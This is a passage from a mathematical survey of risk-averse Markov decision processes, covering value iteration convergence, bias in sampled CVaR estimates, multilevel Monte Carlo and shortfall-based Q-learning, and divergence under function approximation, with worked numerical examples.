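| Expectile | 68.75 | 20.25 | 24.87 | 68.75 | 20.25 | 24.87 |
| Certainty equivalent | 63.93 | 14.14 | 23.73 | 68.93 | 20.32 | 25.29 |
| Mean-CVaR | 59.52 | 9.93 | 22.90 | 69.33 | 20.64 | 26.57 |
| Expectation | 54.42 | 7.62 | 20.13 | 69.94 | 20.64 | 28.19 |

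Only the right half compares policies on the same scale. On the inventory problem, the risk-neutral policy has an expectile risk of 28.19, which is 13 per cent higher than the 24.87 of the expectile-optimal policy. On the other two problems the difference is about 2 per cent, although the choice of measure changes the reported risk much more. For the reservoir, the optimal risk rises from 7.62 under the expectation to 20.25 under the expectile, but the risk-neutral policy is close to optimal for the expectile. The mean-CVaR and risk-neutral policies have the same expectile risk there to four decimal places, probably because they are the same policy.

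The risk-neutral shop orders enough to bring its stock up to 5, but the risk-averse, expectile-optimal shop stops at 2, even though a shortage is the most expensive event. This is probably because costs in this model depend only on the state and action, so an uncertain shortage enters through its expected cost. The expectile then applies only to the value of the stock left over for the next period, and that value varies less when the stock is small. The expectile would cover the shortage itself only if the next state recorded the shortage's size.

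In 30 simulated runs of 1,000 steps, Wang and Delage found that average costs varied less under the risk-averse policy. They suggest that this stability may be useful over shorter periods.

### The entropic measure and its multiplicative form

Relative value iteration for the entropic measure predates the general version by more than two decades, and most of that work uses a multiplicative form. Writing W(x) = exp(βV(x)) turns the entropic Bellman operator into

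W(x) ← min over a of exp(βc(x,a)) E[W(y)],

with y drawn from P(·|x,a). The logarithm inside the risk measure disappears, and subtracting a constant from V becomes dividing W by a positive number. Arapostathis and Borkar (2019), in *On the relative value iteration with a risk-sensitive criterion*, divide by the old value W(x₀) of a reference state. Taking logarithms gives the subtractive algorithm with f(V) = V(x₀). They prove convergence on compact state spaces when the transition probabilities have a continuous, strictly positive density.

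For a fixed policy, the update multiplies W by a matrix with entries exp(βc(x))P(y|x). Repeated multiplication and rescaling is the power method, which finds the matrix's largest eigenvalue, exp(βg). In the two-state example with β = 1, this eigenvalue is 1.902, so g is log 1.902, or about 0.643. The other eigenvalue is 0.429, and the eventual rate of convergence is the ratio of the smaller to the larger, 0.225. The iteration therefore converges faster here with the entropic measure than with the expectation, for which the rate is 0.3.

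Rescaling is much more urgent in this form because W grows exponentially. Without it, W in the two-state example would exceed the largest 64-bit floating-point number, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, after roughly 1,100 iterations.

The early convergence proofs use properties of positive matrices instead of the Doeblin-type condition. Anugu, Pang and Sassone (2026), in *Jacobi-like relative value iteration algorithms for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains*, trace the first to Bielecki and colleagues, who showed in 1999 that several steps together contract the span of log W. That proof assumes an irreducible chain with a positive probability of staying in each state under every action. In 2003, Cavazos-Cadena and Montes-de-Oca removed the assumption about staying by transforming the model. These results matter because the entropic measure can fail the Doeblin-type condition even when the chain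 is irreducible.

The transformation is a form of damping that averages W instead of V. Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant (2023), in *On the Convergence of Modified Policy Iteration in Risk Sensitive Exponential Cost*, describe it as a lazy chain with adjusted costs. If δ is the weight on the old W, the eigenvalue changes from exp(βg) to (1 − δ)exp(βg) + δ, and h stays the same. For the swapping chain with β = 1 and δ = 0.5, the eigenvalue falls from 1.649 to 1.324, and solving the formula for g recovers 0.5. The lazy chain's transition probabilities must also depend on the costs, because high-cost transitions have more weight in the average of W. Murthy and colleagues use this transformation to prove that modified policy iteration converges. That method applies a policy's own operator a few times between policy improvements instead of evaluating the policy exactly.

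Anugu and colleagues avoid a transformation by keeping a separate estimate of g. Each iteration subtracts this estimate from the costs and treats the reference state's value as zero when that state comes next. It then adds a fraction of the reference state's new value to the estimate. If the chain is irreducible under every stationary policy, the method converges geometrically for small enough fractions and a starting estimate between g and the largest cost. It also converges on the swapping chain, where, with state 2 as the reference, β = 1 and a fraction of 0.5, the error oscillates while shrinking at a rate of about 0.71 per step.

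Their other version uses each new value as soon as it is available, as the Gauss–Seidel method does for linear equations. In tests on a queue of limited capacity, this version did particularly well when β was large. Larger fractions sped up progress but did not always lead to convergence, so in the experiments they started with large ones and reduced them near the solution.

### Rates without a span contraction

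When T contracts the span, the error falls geometrically. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward MDPs*, study how fast an algorithm can converge without that assumption when rewards are evaluated by expectation. They measure the error by ‖TV − V − g‖, which is zero exactly when V solves the optimality equation. They consider damping with θ = 0.5 and an alternative called anchoring, which averages the new values with the starting function V₀ instead of the current one. The weight on V₀ at step k is 2/(k + 2), so it shrinks toward zero.

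Their bounds for a constant g also hold with any monetary risk map for which the optimality equation has a solution. The bounds apply to every non-expansive map with a fixed point, and subtracting g from T gives such a map, with fixed point h. In the table, S is the span of V₀ − h, and the last column gives the bounds for the two-state example with CVaR, where S = 1.6.

| Method | Assumption | Error after k steps | Steps that guarantee 0.01 |
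|---|---|---|---|
| Relative value iteration | T contracts the span with modulus m | at most mᵏS | 6 |
| Anchored | the optimality equation has a solution | at most 4S/(k + 1) | 639 |
| Damped, θ = 0.5 | the optimality equation has a solution | at most 2S/√(πk) | 32,595 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and damping does better in the example, where it converges geometrically at the rate of 0.69 found above. Lee and Ryu also prove a lower bound for any method that combines the starting function with the changes TV − V computed so far. For every k, there is a unichain MDP with a single action on which every such method has an error of at least S/(2(k + 1)) after k steps. Anchoring's guarantee is therefore within a factor of 8 of the best possible for these methods. Since the expectation is itself a coherent risk measure, the lower bound also applies to any guarantee that covers all risk maps.

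In *Revisiting Value Iteration*, Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025) argue that this view is too pessimistic. They prove geometric convergence in span when the optimal policy is unique and unichain. The number of iterations grows with the square of the number of states and the logarithm of the required accuracy. This is consistent with Lee and Ryu's lower bound, because their worst case for k steps has at least k + 2 states, so an MDP of fixed size can be that slow only for a limited number of steps. Aperiodicity is also necessary, since the swapping chain has a single unichain policy, yet the iteration never converges on it without damping.

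With a risk map, these conditions must also hold for the chains that the opponent can create. The only policy of the three-state chain meets them under the true probabilities but not under CVaR. Akian and Naepels obtain a geometric rate for games by requiring a single recurrent class under every pair of plans for the two players. Let p be the smallest positive probability of moving to a different state under any pair of pure plans. With damping weight θ = p/(1 + p), the span contracts with modulus 1 − θᵏ over k steps, for some k no larger than the number of states. If every pair of plans gives an irreducible chain on n states, the modulus improves to 1 − nθᵏ, though k may be larger, up to n. For the swapping chain, p = 1, θ = 0.5, n = 2 and k = 1, so the modulus is zero and the damped iteration finds the correct gap in one step. For larger models the guarantee can be very weak. With p = 0.1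 and k = 5, the guaranteed reduction in the span over five steps is only about 0.0006 per cent.

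## Estimated risk and approximate value functions

Every algorithm so far applies T exactly, which requires the transition probabilities and a table with one entry per state or state-action pair. A learning system may have only a sample of observed transitions, and a large problem has too many states for a table. Risk-neutral methods average samples when the probabilities are unknown and fit a simpler function to the values when the table would be too large. With a non-linear risk measure, averaging samples can give the wrong answer, and fitting a function can cause divergence.

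### Why one sampled transition is not enough

Q-learning stores a value Q(x,a) for each state-action pair. After action a in state x leads to state x′, the algorithm moves Q(x,a) a small step towards the target c(x,a) + γ min over a′ of Q(x′,a′). Each target is noisy, but its mean is the exact risk-neutral update, and gradually shrinking the step size averages out the noise.

A version that applies CVaR to the value of the single observed next state still converges to the risk-neutral answer. One observation is a distribution with only one value, and every monetary risk measure assigns a cost that is certain its own value, so the target does not change. In the exit chain with p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the algorithm returns 5.26 at every level α, although the nested CVaR is 6.79 at level 0.05 and 10 at level 0.1.

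Suppose instead that we draw N next states from the same pair and compute the CVaR of the sample, which is called the plug-in estimate. For every finite N, this estimate is too low on average unless α is zero or the cost is certain. This is because CVaR is computed by minimising a formula over a threshold ξ. At the threshold ξ* that is optimal under the true distribution, the sample version of the formula has the correct mean. The plug-in estimate minimises over ξ again for each sample, so it is never higher than the sample version at ξ*, and it is sometimes strictly lower, for example when all N draws equal the same number other than ξ*.

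The table shows the bias for the cost used earlier, which is 0, 10 or 100 with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The last column gives the value that Q-learning approaches in the exit chain if it uses the plug-in estimate from N fresh samples at every update.

| Samples N | Mean plug-in CVaR of the cost, α = 0.8 | Limit in the exit chain, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 5.26 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 5.38 |
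| 5 | 45.2 | 5.70 |
| 10 | 50.3 | 6.10 |
| 100 | 54.99 | 6.77 |
| Exact | 55 | 6.79 |

Running the algorithm for longer does not help, because shrinking steps average many estimates that all have the same bias.

### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Wang and Delage remove the bias with multilevel Monte Carlo, a method that estimates the limit of a sequence of approximations from a randomly chosen term. For each state-action pair, the estimator works as follows:

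1. Draw a random level N, where N = k has probability r(1 − r)ᵏ for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.
2. Draw 2ᴺ⁺¹ next states and split them into two halves.
3. Compute the plug-in target from all the samples and from each half. Let Δ be the first of these minus the average of the other two.
4. Use the target from a single sample plus Δ divided by r(1 − r)ᴺ.

At level k, the mean of Δ is the improvement in the plug-in target when the sample size doubles from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ⁺¹. For the cost in the table, this is 22.2 − 12 = 10.2 at level 0. Dividing Δ by the probability of its level makes each improvement count once on average. The sum starts at the single-sample value and includes every doubling, so its mean is the exact risk.

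The condition that guarantees finite variance makes the expected number of samples per update infinite. Wang and Delage assume that the risks of two distributions differ by at most a fixed multiple of their Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The mean of Δ² at level k is then at most a fixed multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. The variance is finite if the sum of 2⁻ᵏ/(r(1 − r)ᵏ) over all levels is finite, which requires r < 1/2. The expected number of samples is the sum of r(1 − r)ᵏ2ᵏ⁺¹, which equals 2r/(2r − 1) if r > 1/2 and is infinite otherwise.

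Wang and Delage tested several values of r on a random MDP with three states and three actions, where the optimal average risk was 0.2968. Each row below summarises 100 runs of 1,000 iterations. The expected sample counts are the formula's value multiplied by 9 state-action pairs and 1,000 iterations.

| r | Expected samples | Average samples used | Mean estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
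| 0.49 | infinite | 202,616 | 0.2956 | 0.0159 |
| 0.50 | infinite | 174,297 | 0.2973 | 0.0163 |
| 0.55 | 99,000 | 92,636 | 0.2976 | 0.0153 |
| 0.60 | 54,000 | 52,501 | 0.2974 | 0.0164 |
| 0.75 | 27,000 | 26,955 | 0.3002 | 0.0210 |
| 0.90 | 20,250 | 20,257 | 0.2902 | 0.0326 |

The averages in the first two rows are finite only because the experiment made finitely many draws. Very high levels are rare, but a single update at one of them can need more samples than all the other updates combined. The estimates at r = 0.60 were about as accurate as those at r = 0.49 and used a quarter of the samples.

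Values of r between 1/2 and 3/4 may work because the assumed bound on Δ² is often pessimistic. If the risk depends smoothly on the transition probabilities, the errors proportional to the sampling noise cancel between the whole sample and its halves. The mean of Δ² then shrinks like 4⁻ᵏ, and the variance is finite for r below 3/4. Wang and Delage cite a similar range from work on discounted robust MDPs, but leave open whether their algorithm has a finite-sample guarantee.

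With this estimator, they prove that relative Q-learning for average cost converges almost surely to a solution of the optimality equation. The proof requires the Doeblin-type condition and step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. It also requires R(sv)/s to converge as s grows, which keeps the iterates bounded. Coherent measures always meet this last condition, so the result covers CVaR, alone or mixed with the mean, in every model where it satisfies the Doeblin-type condition.

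### A root-finding update for shortfall measures

Some risk measures need only one sampled transition per update. A utility-based shortfall measure is the number m that solves E[ℓ(X − m)] = 0, where the loss function ℓ is increasing and zero at zero. This equation contains an ordinary expectation, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of its left-hand side for any m. The learning rule is

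Q(x,a) ← Q(x,a) + step × ℓ(target − Q(x,a)).

For the expectile, ℓ multiplies positive errors by τ and negative ones by 1 − τ. In the exit chain with γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.8, staying in state 1 gives a target of 1 + 0.9v(1) and leaving gives a target of 1. The upward and downward moves balance when

0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.1v(1)) = 0.1 × 0.2 × (v(1) − 1),

so v(1) = 8.04. This is the exact nested expectile, although the algorithm never estimates a distribution.

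Shen, Tobia and colleagues proposed this approach for discounted problems in 2014. Wang and Delage adapt it to average cost by subtracting f(Q), the number that keeps relative values bounded, from the target inside ℓ. The algorithm can learn from transitions that another policy generated, whereas the multilevel estimator must sample the same pair repeatedly. However, nobody has proved that the average-cost version converges.

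The usual proof for average cost approximates learning with small steps by a continuous-time trajectory and compares it with a simpler trajectory in which the constant g replaces f(Q). In the risk-neutral case, the two trajectories differ only by a number that is the same for every state-action pair. A non-linear ℓ breaks this relation because the same constant changes the values of pairs with positive and negative errors at different rates.

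On a random MDP with 10 states and 5 actions, Wang and Delage gave each algorithm about 300,000 transitions to learn an optimal expectile risk of −0.1076. The root-finding estimates had a standard deviation of 0.0029, or 0.0030 when the algorithm updated all state-action pairs together, compared with at least 0.0089 for multilevel Monte Carlo. The policies from root-finding had an average risk of −0.1076, equal to the optimum to four decimal places, while the best average for the multilevel method was −0.1065. Convergence was slower for values of τ further from 0.5.

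### Learning the threshold of CVaR

CVaR is not a shortfall measure, but its minimisation formula also contains an ordinary expectation. For a fixed threshold y, a sampled next-state value X gives the estimate

G(X,y) = y + (X − y)₊/(1 − α),

whose mean is at least the CVaR and equals it when y is the value-at-risk. An error in y therefore biases the estimate upwards, whereas the plug-in estimate is biased downwards. The algorithm can learn y from the same samples. It raises y by α/(1 − α) times a step size when X exceeds y and otherwise lowers it by the step size. These moves balance when X exceeds y with probability 1 − α.

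Even with the correct threshold, single estimates are noisy. For the example cost at α = 0.8, the threshold is 10, so G is 460 when the cost is 100 and 10 otherwise. Its mean is 55, as required, but its standard deviation is 135, compared with about 30 for the cost itself.

Huang and Haskell generalise this idea to risk measures of the form min over y, max over z of E[G(X,y,z)]. This form covers optimised certainty equivalents, mean-semideviation and finite mixtures of CVaR with uncertain weights. For mean-semideviation, for example, y estimates the mean of X. The algorithm's inner loop uses sampled subgradients of G to take descent steps in y and ascent steps in z, and averages recent values to reduce noise. The outer loop uses the estimated risk in a Q-learning update.

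Huang and Haskell prove almost sure convergence for discounted costs and also give a rate. If the step size after n visits to a pair is n⁻ᵏ, with k between 1/2 and 1, the algorithm reaches accuracy ε with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of iterations of order

(log(1/(δε))/ε²)^(1/k) + (log(1/ε))^(1/(1−k)).

Raising k towards 1 brings the first term close to 1/ε² but makes the exponent in the second term grow without limit. With k = 0.8, the first term grows like ε⁻²·⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the second grows like the fifth power of log(1/ε).

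Ruszczyński and Zhang avoid the inner loop by treating y as part of the action and storing Q(x,a,y), so the minimisation over actions also finds the threshold. One observed transition then gives an unbiased target for each fixed (x,a,y) if the next-state values are correct. The drawback is that the action now includes a continuous variable.

### Learning CVaR with a fixed budget

Wu, Lei and Huang (2026), in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, study how to divide a fixed number of samples between the two loops, which an asymptotic theorem does not settle. They identify the threshold as a source of instability. At α = 0.8, the estimate for a sample X above the threshold y is 5X − 4y. If y is 1 too low, the target is 4 too high, and the outer loop spreads the error to other states. Their values then rise, which moves the correct thresholds further from the current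 estimates.

Wu and colleagues kept the CVaR estimate but changed the training procedure in six stages. They tested it on daily Bitcoin trading, with 27 market states, six possible positions and 856,000 samples. The table shows how much, on average, one application of the Bellman operator changes the learned Q, using the training data as the transition distribution. Each row includes all earlier changes, and the numbers are averages over 20 random seeds.

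| Change added | Mean Bellman residual |
|---|---|
| None (fixed settings) | 1.2202 |
| Separate inner step sizes for each pair | 3.5297 |
| Inner steps that also shrink with the outer steps | 0.6122 |
| Early correction of y towards observed values | 0.6080 |
| Even coverage of actions first, then mostly the best ones | 0.2369 |
| Averaging over more of the inner estimates as training proceeds | 0.2251 |
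| Settings calculated from observed losses, γ and the budget | 0.1854 |

The first change almost triples the residual, because it leaves the steps too large late in training. The early correction has little effect here, but it matters when the steps for y are very small. In a stress test at the two smallest step scales, every run without the correction diverged and every run with it succeeded.

These results show that the complete procedure comes closer to a fixed point of the estimated model, but Wu and colleagues do not prove that it converges. A small average residual also does not guarantee accurate values in every state. Because of the contraction, the largest error in Q is at most the largest residual divided by 1 − γ, and the largest residual fell less than the average, from 4.69 to 1.33.

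On later price data, the learned policy gained 23.6 per cent after transaction costs, while holding Bitcoin throughout gained 35.4 per cent. The policy's largest loss from a peak was 6.5 per cent, compared with 52.2 per cent for holding Bitcoin. The experiment is a limited test of sequential planning because it uses only one price history and the trader's position does not affect the next market state in the model.

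### Mini-batch risk measures

Changing the objective so that the plug-in estimate is unbiased is an alternative to correcting the bias of a small sample. *Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning* defines the mini-batch risk of X as the expected plug-in risk of N independent copies of X, for a fixed N. This measure is coherent whenever the original is. In the exit chain, the limit of 6.10 is the exact value for mini-batch CVaR with N = 10 and α = 0.05.

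The simplest example is the expected maximum of N draws. With N = 2, it assigns the example cost a risk of 22.2, and mixing it with the mean makes it less risk-averse. CVaR at any level of at least 1/2 becomes this measure when N = 2, since the worst half of two draws is the larger one. The batch size is therefore part of the decision maker's attitude to risk, so increasing it changes the problem.

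Mini-batches also fix some of the failures of CVaR without discounting. If some state z has probability at least p_z from every state-action pair, then all N draws are z with probability at least p_zᴺ, and the plug-in risk is then v(z). Raising v(z) by some amount therefore raises the mini-batch risk by at least p_zᴺ times that amount, so the Doeblin-type condition holds with κ = p_zᴺ. In the exit chain with p = 0.1 and N = 2, the weight on staying in state 1 is 0.99 and the total undiscounted risk is 100, whereas under ordinary CVaR at any level of at least 0.1 the total is infinite.

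### Mean-square errors and the loss of contraction

When there are too many states for a table, a common approach is to describe each state by a few features and restrict v to a weighted sum of them. Each iteration applies T and then fits the weights by least squares. The fit minimises the average squared error over visited states, so the natural norm is

‖v‖_q = √(Σ q(x)v(x)²),

where q(x) is the long-run share of time that a fixed policy spends in state x. The least-squares fit is non-expansive in this norm because it is a projection. The expectation is also non-expansive, since squaring an average never gives more than averaging the squares, and the next state has distribution q if the current one does. Risk-neutral policy evaluation therefore keeps its modulus of γ.

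CVaR can enlarge distances in this norm. For any two functions v and w, the dual representation gives

|R(v|x) − R(w|x)| ≤ max over Q of E_Q|v − w| ≤ max over Q of √(E_Q[(v − w)²]) ≤ √(E[(v − w)²]/(1 − α)).

The last step holds because no distribution Q in the risk envelope multiplies a probability by more than 1/(1 − α). Squaring and averaging over the current state gives

‖Rv − Rw‖_q ≤ ‖v − w‖_q/√(1 − α).

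This constant cannot be improved. Suppose the next state has distribution q regardless of the current state, and some set of states has total probability 1 − α. Let v be 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere, and let w be 0 everywhere. Then ‖v − w‖_q is √(1 − α). From every state, the CVaR of v is 1 and that of w is 0, so the distance after applying R is 1.

The modulus of the iteration is therefore at most γ/√(1 − α). This bound is below 1 only if α < 1 − γ², which limits α to values below 0.0975 when γ = 0.95 and below about 0.02 when γ = 0.99. For other coherent measures, the same proof gives the bound γ√M, where M is the largest factor by which the envelope can raise a probability.

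| Measure | M | Contraction guaranteed at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 1 | always |
| CVaR | 1/(1 − α) | α < 0.0975 |
| Mean-CVaR, α = 0.8 | 5 − 4η | η > 0.973 |
| Mean-semideviation | at most 1 + λ | λ < 0.108 |
| Mean mixed with the maximum of two draws, with weight w on the maximum | at most 1 + w | w < 0.108 |

Divergence can happen when the bound fails. Suppose that every state costs 1 and that the next state is always A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. The only allowed functions have v(A) = θ and v(B) = θ/2. With γ = 0.95 and CVaR at level 0.8, the worst fifth of outcomes is state A, so T assigns both states the value 1 + 0.95θ. The least-squares fit to a constant k is θ = 1.5k, so the iteration is

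θ ← 1.5(1 + 0.95θ) = 1.5 + 1.425θ,

which grows without limit. The exact nested value is only 20 in both states. With the expectation, the same method gives θ ← 1.5 + 0.855θ and converges to 10.3. That is a poor approximation, because the feature cannot represent a constant, but it is stable.

*Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning* proves that projected policy evaluation converges geometrically if γ√(1 + D) < 1, where D is the largest relative change that the envelope allows in any transition probability. D includes decreases as well as increases, so it is at least 1 whenever CVaR can remove a possible next state. The condition then requires γ below 0.71, even at small α. The derivation above needs only a limit on increases and gives a weaker condition on γ.

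### Other ways to handle large state spaces

The analysis of approximate value iteration, the approach of Yu and colleagues, can still use the sup norm. If every fit is within ε of Tv in every state, the contraction limits the accumulated error to ε/(1 − γ). Such a fit is difficult to guarantee because least squares controls only the average squared error. An error of 1 in a state with probability 0.0001 adds 0.01 to the mean-square norm, but a risk measure may give that state much more weight.

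Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, instead adjust the parameters of a policy directly. They aim only for a local optimum because the risk can depend on the parameters in a complicated, non-convex way. For the CVaR of a total cost Z with value-at-risk ξ, the gradient is

E[∇log P(ω) (Z − ξ)₊]/(1 − α),

where P(ω) is the probability of the whole path ω under the policy. Sampled paths therefore suffice to estimate it. Tamar and colleagues write the formula as a mean over paths with Z > ξ, which is correct only if those paths have total probability 1 − α. For the example cost at α = 0.8, they have probability 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the formula doubles the gradient. For nested risk, their method also learns an approximate value function, so approximation errors remain a concern.

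Ruszczyński and Zhang avoid projection errors by assuming more about the model. In their multipattern MDPs, the risk map is a weighted average of d unknown coherent measures ρⱼ:

R(v|x,a) = Σ φⱼ(x,a)ρⱼ(v).

The features φⱼ(x,a) are known, non-negative and sum to 1, and the cost is also linear in them. Applying the Bellman operator to any v then gives a Q that is linear in the features. This does not hold in the two-state example, because T produces a constant that the single feature cannot represent. It always holds for a table with one feature per state-action pair, but then the number of features d equals the number of state-action pairs.

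Their algorithm covers problems with a fixed number of steps H and uses mini-batch risk. In each episode, it draws N next states at every step and later fits Q to the plug-in targets by regression. It also lowers the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions to encourage exploration. Over K episodes, the total excess of the nested risk over the optimum is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

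d^(3/2) H (1 + M + M² + … + M^(H−1)) √K,

where M is again a limit on how much the risk measure can raise a probability. The powers arise because the algorithm gathers data under the true probabilities, while the risk measure can give M times as much weight to poorly explored states at each step. For the maximum of N draws, M = N. With H = 8, the sum is 8 for the expectation, 255 for the maximum of two draws and about 49 for an equal mixture of that maximum and the mean. Ruszczyński and Zhang cite a lower bound for the entropic measure which shows that exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable in general.

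The algorithm was tested on a problem in which eight jobs of random value arrive one at a time and each goes to a different worker, for a reward equal to the job's value times the worker's weight. This problem has an exact linear solution even with mini-batch risk. With N = 2 and equal weights on the mean and the worse of the two draws, the learned risk-averse policy had a lower standard deviation of total reward than the learned risk-neutral policy (0.585 against 0.608) and a slightly lower mean (2.432 against 2.449). Both policies came from a faster variant, not covered by the theorem, that recalculates the best actions for only about 1 per cent of stored batches in each episode. In a separate risk-neutral test with N = 1, this variant cut training time from 1,150 to 603 seconds with no significant loss of reward.

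## Recovering the risk-neutral results

The expectation is itself a coherent risk measure, so a theorem about risk maps ought to contain a risk-neutral theorem as a special case. One test is to set R = E and compare the result with the best classical theorem. Another is to keep a risk measure such as CVaR, let its risk aversion shrink towards zero, and check whether the values approach the risk-neutral ones. The two tests can give different results. For average cost, setting R = E in the contraction theorem recovers only part of the classical result, but the values still converge to the risk-neutral ones in models that the theorem does not cover.

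### Substituting the expectation

The table compares the assumptions for finite MDPs, except in the second row, where costs may be unbounded.

| Result | Classical assumption | Risk-aware assumption | The same with R = E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted cost, value iteration converges | γ < 1 | γ < 1, R monetary | γ < 1 |
| Discounted unbounded cost, value iteration converges | E[b] ≤ m·b with γm < 1 | R(b) ≤ m·b with γm < 1, R coherent | E[b] ≤ m·b with γm < 1 |
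| Total cost, value iteration converges | transient | uniformly risk-transient | transient |
| Average cost, differences between states converge | unichain and aperiodic | Doeblin-type condition | one state can follow every state-action pair |
| Average cost, optimality equation has a solution | weakly communicating | weakly communicating under every kernel in the envelope, R coherent | weakly communicating |
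| Average cost, vₙ/n converges | none | R coherent | none |

Setting the risk measure to the expectation recovers the full discounted theorem, with the same modulus γ, the same stopping rule and a stationary optimal policy. Shen and colleagues therefore describe the classical discounted problem as a special case of theirs.

For total cost, uniform risk-transience reduces to ordinary transience when the risk measure is the expectation. Risk-neutral value iteration also converges in some models that are not transient. Suppose a state offers a choice between waiting at a cost of 1 per step and entering the goal at a cost of 5. The policy that always waits never reaches the goal, but value iteration, v ← min(1 + v, 5), starts at 0 and reaches the correct value of 5 in five iterations. This example satisfies Uğurlu's assumption that at least one policy has finite risk, although it is not risk-transient.

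### What the average-cost contraction leaves out

With R = E, the Doeblin-type condition holds exactly when some state z is a possible next state from every state-action pair. If such a z exists, ν(v) = v(z) satisfies the condition. If there is no such state, every state y has a state-action pair that never leads to it, so raising v(y) cannot raise ν. Raising all the values one at a time would then leave ν unchanged, as in the swapping chain, which contradicts translation invariance.

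An MDP with such a state z is unichain, because every policy keeps returning to z, and aperiodic, because z can follow itself. The converse is false. In the irreducible, aperiodic chain met earlier, state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and state 3 to states 1 and 2 with probability 0.5 each. No state can follow all three, so the risk-aware theorem with R = E does not cover this chain, although classical theory does. If the cost is 1 in state 1 and 0 in the others, the expected average cost is 0.2, and the error in the differences between states shrinks at an eventual rate of about 0.71 per step.

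Wang and Delage acknowledge the gap and conjecture that their strong ergodicity assumption could be weakened. It requires that such a z exists and that every stationary policy gives an irreducible chain. Irreducibility can be dropped, because their proof of the Doeblin-type condition never uses it. The state z is still needed as long as the convergence proof relies on the Doeblin-type condition, because the argument about raising values one at a time applies to every risk map that ignores impossible next states.

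The classical way around this is to look several steps ahead. Contractions that shrink the span once every J iterations give a geometric rate, and Mustafin and colleagues trace their use to the late 1970s and early 1980s. The method extends to coherent measures under which every next state keeps at least a share ε of its true probability, such as mean-CVaR with ε = η. Suppose that, for any two starting states and any two sequences of decision rules, the true distributions of the state J steps later overlap by at least s, where the overlap is the sum over states of the smaller of the two probabilities. The opponent can reduce the probability of a J-step path to no less than εᴶ times its true value, so the distorted distributions overlap by at least εᴶs. J applications of T therefore multiply the span of the difference between two functions by at most 1 − εᴶs.

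With ε = 1, this is the classical J-step contraction. In the three-state chain, J = 3 and s = 0.5, so mean-CVaR with η = 0.5 has a modulus of at most 0.94 over three steps. The extension supports Wang and Delage's conjecture for planning with a known model. It does not settle the conjecture for their Q-learning proof, which uses the one-step contraction, and it does not cover pure CVaR, for which ε is zero.

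Another option is to change the seminorm. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs one from the transition matrices of all deterministic policies and all kernels in the uncertainty set. Like the span, this seminorm does not change when a constant is added to the value function, and the optimal worst-case operator is a one-step contraction under it.

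For the entropic measure, it is enough that the chain is irreducible and aperiodic under every stationary policy, the weaker condition mentioned earlier. Wang and Delage credit this condition to Cavazos-Cadena and Fernández-Gaucherand (1999), *Controlled Markov chains with risk-sensitive criteria*, but the main assumption in that paper's abstract is a simultaneous Doeblin condition, for models with countably many states. For finite models, the several-step contraction of Bielecki and colleagues supports the weaker condition more directly, and Murthy and colleagues need only irreducibility because of their lazy-chain transformation.

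Even this condition does not cover every unichain, aperiodic chain. The exit chain is both, yet with p = 0.1 and β = 0.5 its average entropic risk is 0.79 from state 1 and 0 from state 0. Where irreducibility fails, Murthy and colleagues suggest adding a small probability, proportional to ε, of jumping to any state, and put the resulting loss of optimality at order ε. The values can change far more than that. In the exit chain, an arbitrarily small chance of returning to state 1 raises state 0's average entropic risk from 0 to about 0.79. Under the expectation, the same change raises the average cost only by order ε.

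### Results that need no contraction

The optimality equation can have a solution even when T does not contract, and substituting the expectation for the risk measure then recovers the classical theorem. An MDP is weakly communicating if it has a set of states in which each state can be reached from every other under some policy, and all states outside the set are transient under every policy. This condition is weaker than unichain. For example, an MDP with two states that each offer the actions "stay" and "switch" is weakly communicating because "switch" leads from each state to the other, but it is not unichain because the policy that always stays has two recurrent classes.

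Wang and Si prove that the equation has a solution if the MDP is weakly communicating under every kernel the opponent can choose and the uncertainty sets are compact and separate for each state-action pair. The envelopes of a coherent risk map on a finite MDP meet the conditions on the uncertainty sets. When R = E, there is only one kernel, and the theorem becomes the classical one. As in the classical case, h need not be unique up to a constant.

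In the two-state example, suppose switching succeeds with probability 0.1 and only state 1 has a cost, which is 1 per step. CVaR at any level below 0.1 leaves some chance of success, so the average risk is 0 from both states. At level 0.1, the opponent can block every switch, and the average risk from state 1 rises to 1.

If the average cost depends on the starting state, a single number g cannot describe it. Classical theory still guarantees that vₙ/n converges to the optimal average cost from each state. Wang and Atia (2026) prove the same for compact uncertainty sets, with no condition on the chain, in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*. One stationary deterministic policy is also optimal from every state. For the exit chain under CVaR at level 0.1, v₀ = 0 gives vₙ/n = (1, 0) at every step.

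Their optimality equations use a function g(x) in place of the constant. Converted to costs, the first equation is

g(x) = min over a, max over q in U(x,a), of Σ q(y)g(y).

The second equation determines h and has the form of the usual average-risk equation, except that each player may use only choices that are optimal in the first. The order matters because over a long horizon any difference in g outweighs a bounded difference in h. In the exit chain at level 0.1, g = (1, 0) solves the first equation. The opponent must then keep the process in state 1, so the second equation becomes 1 + h(1) = 1 + h(1) and has a solution, although the equation with a constant g has none.

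When R = E, these become the classical equations for multichain MDPs, which always have a solution in a finite model. With a risk map, a solution exists if every envelope has finitely many corners, as for CVaR, mean-CVaR and mean-semideviation with exponent 1. The envelope of the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) is curved, so the previous condition does not cover it. For EVaR, Wang and Atia's condition amounts to α being smaller than every positive transition probability below 1. They also show that a solution can fail to exist for curved sets of this kind once the opponent can remove a transition.

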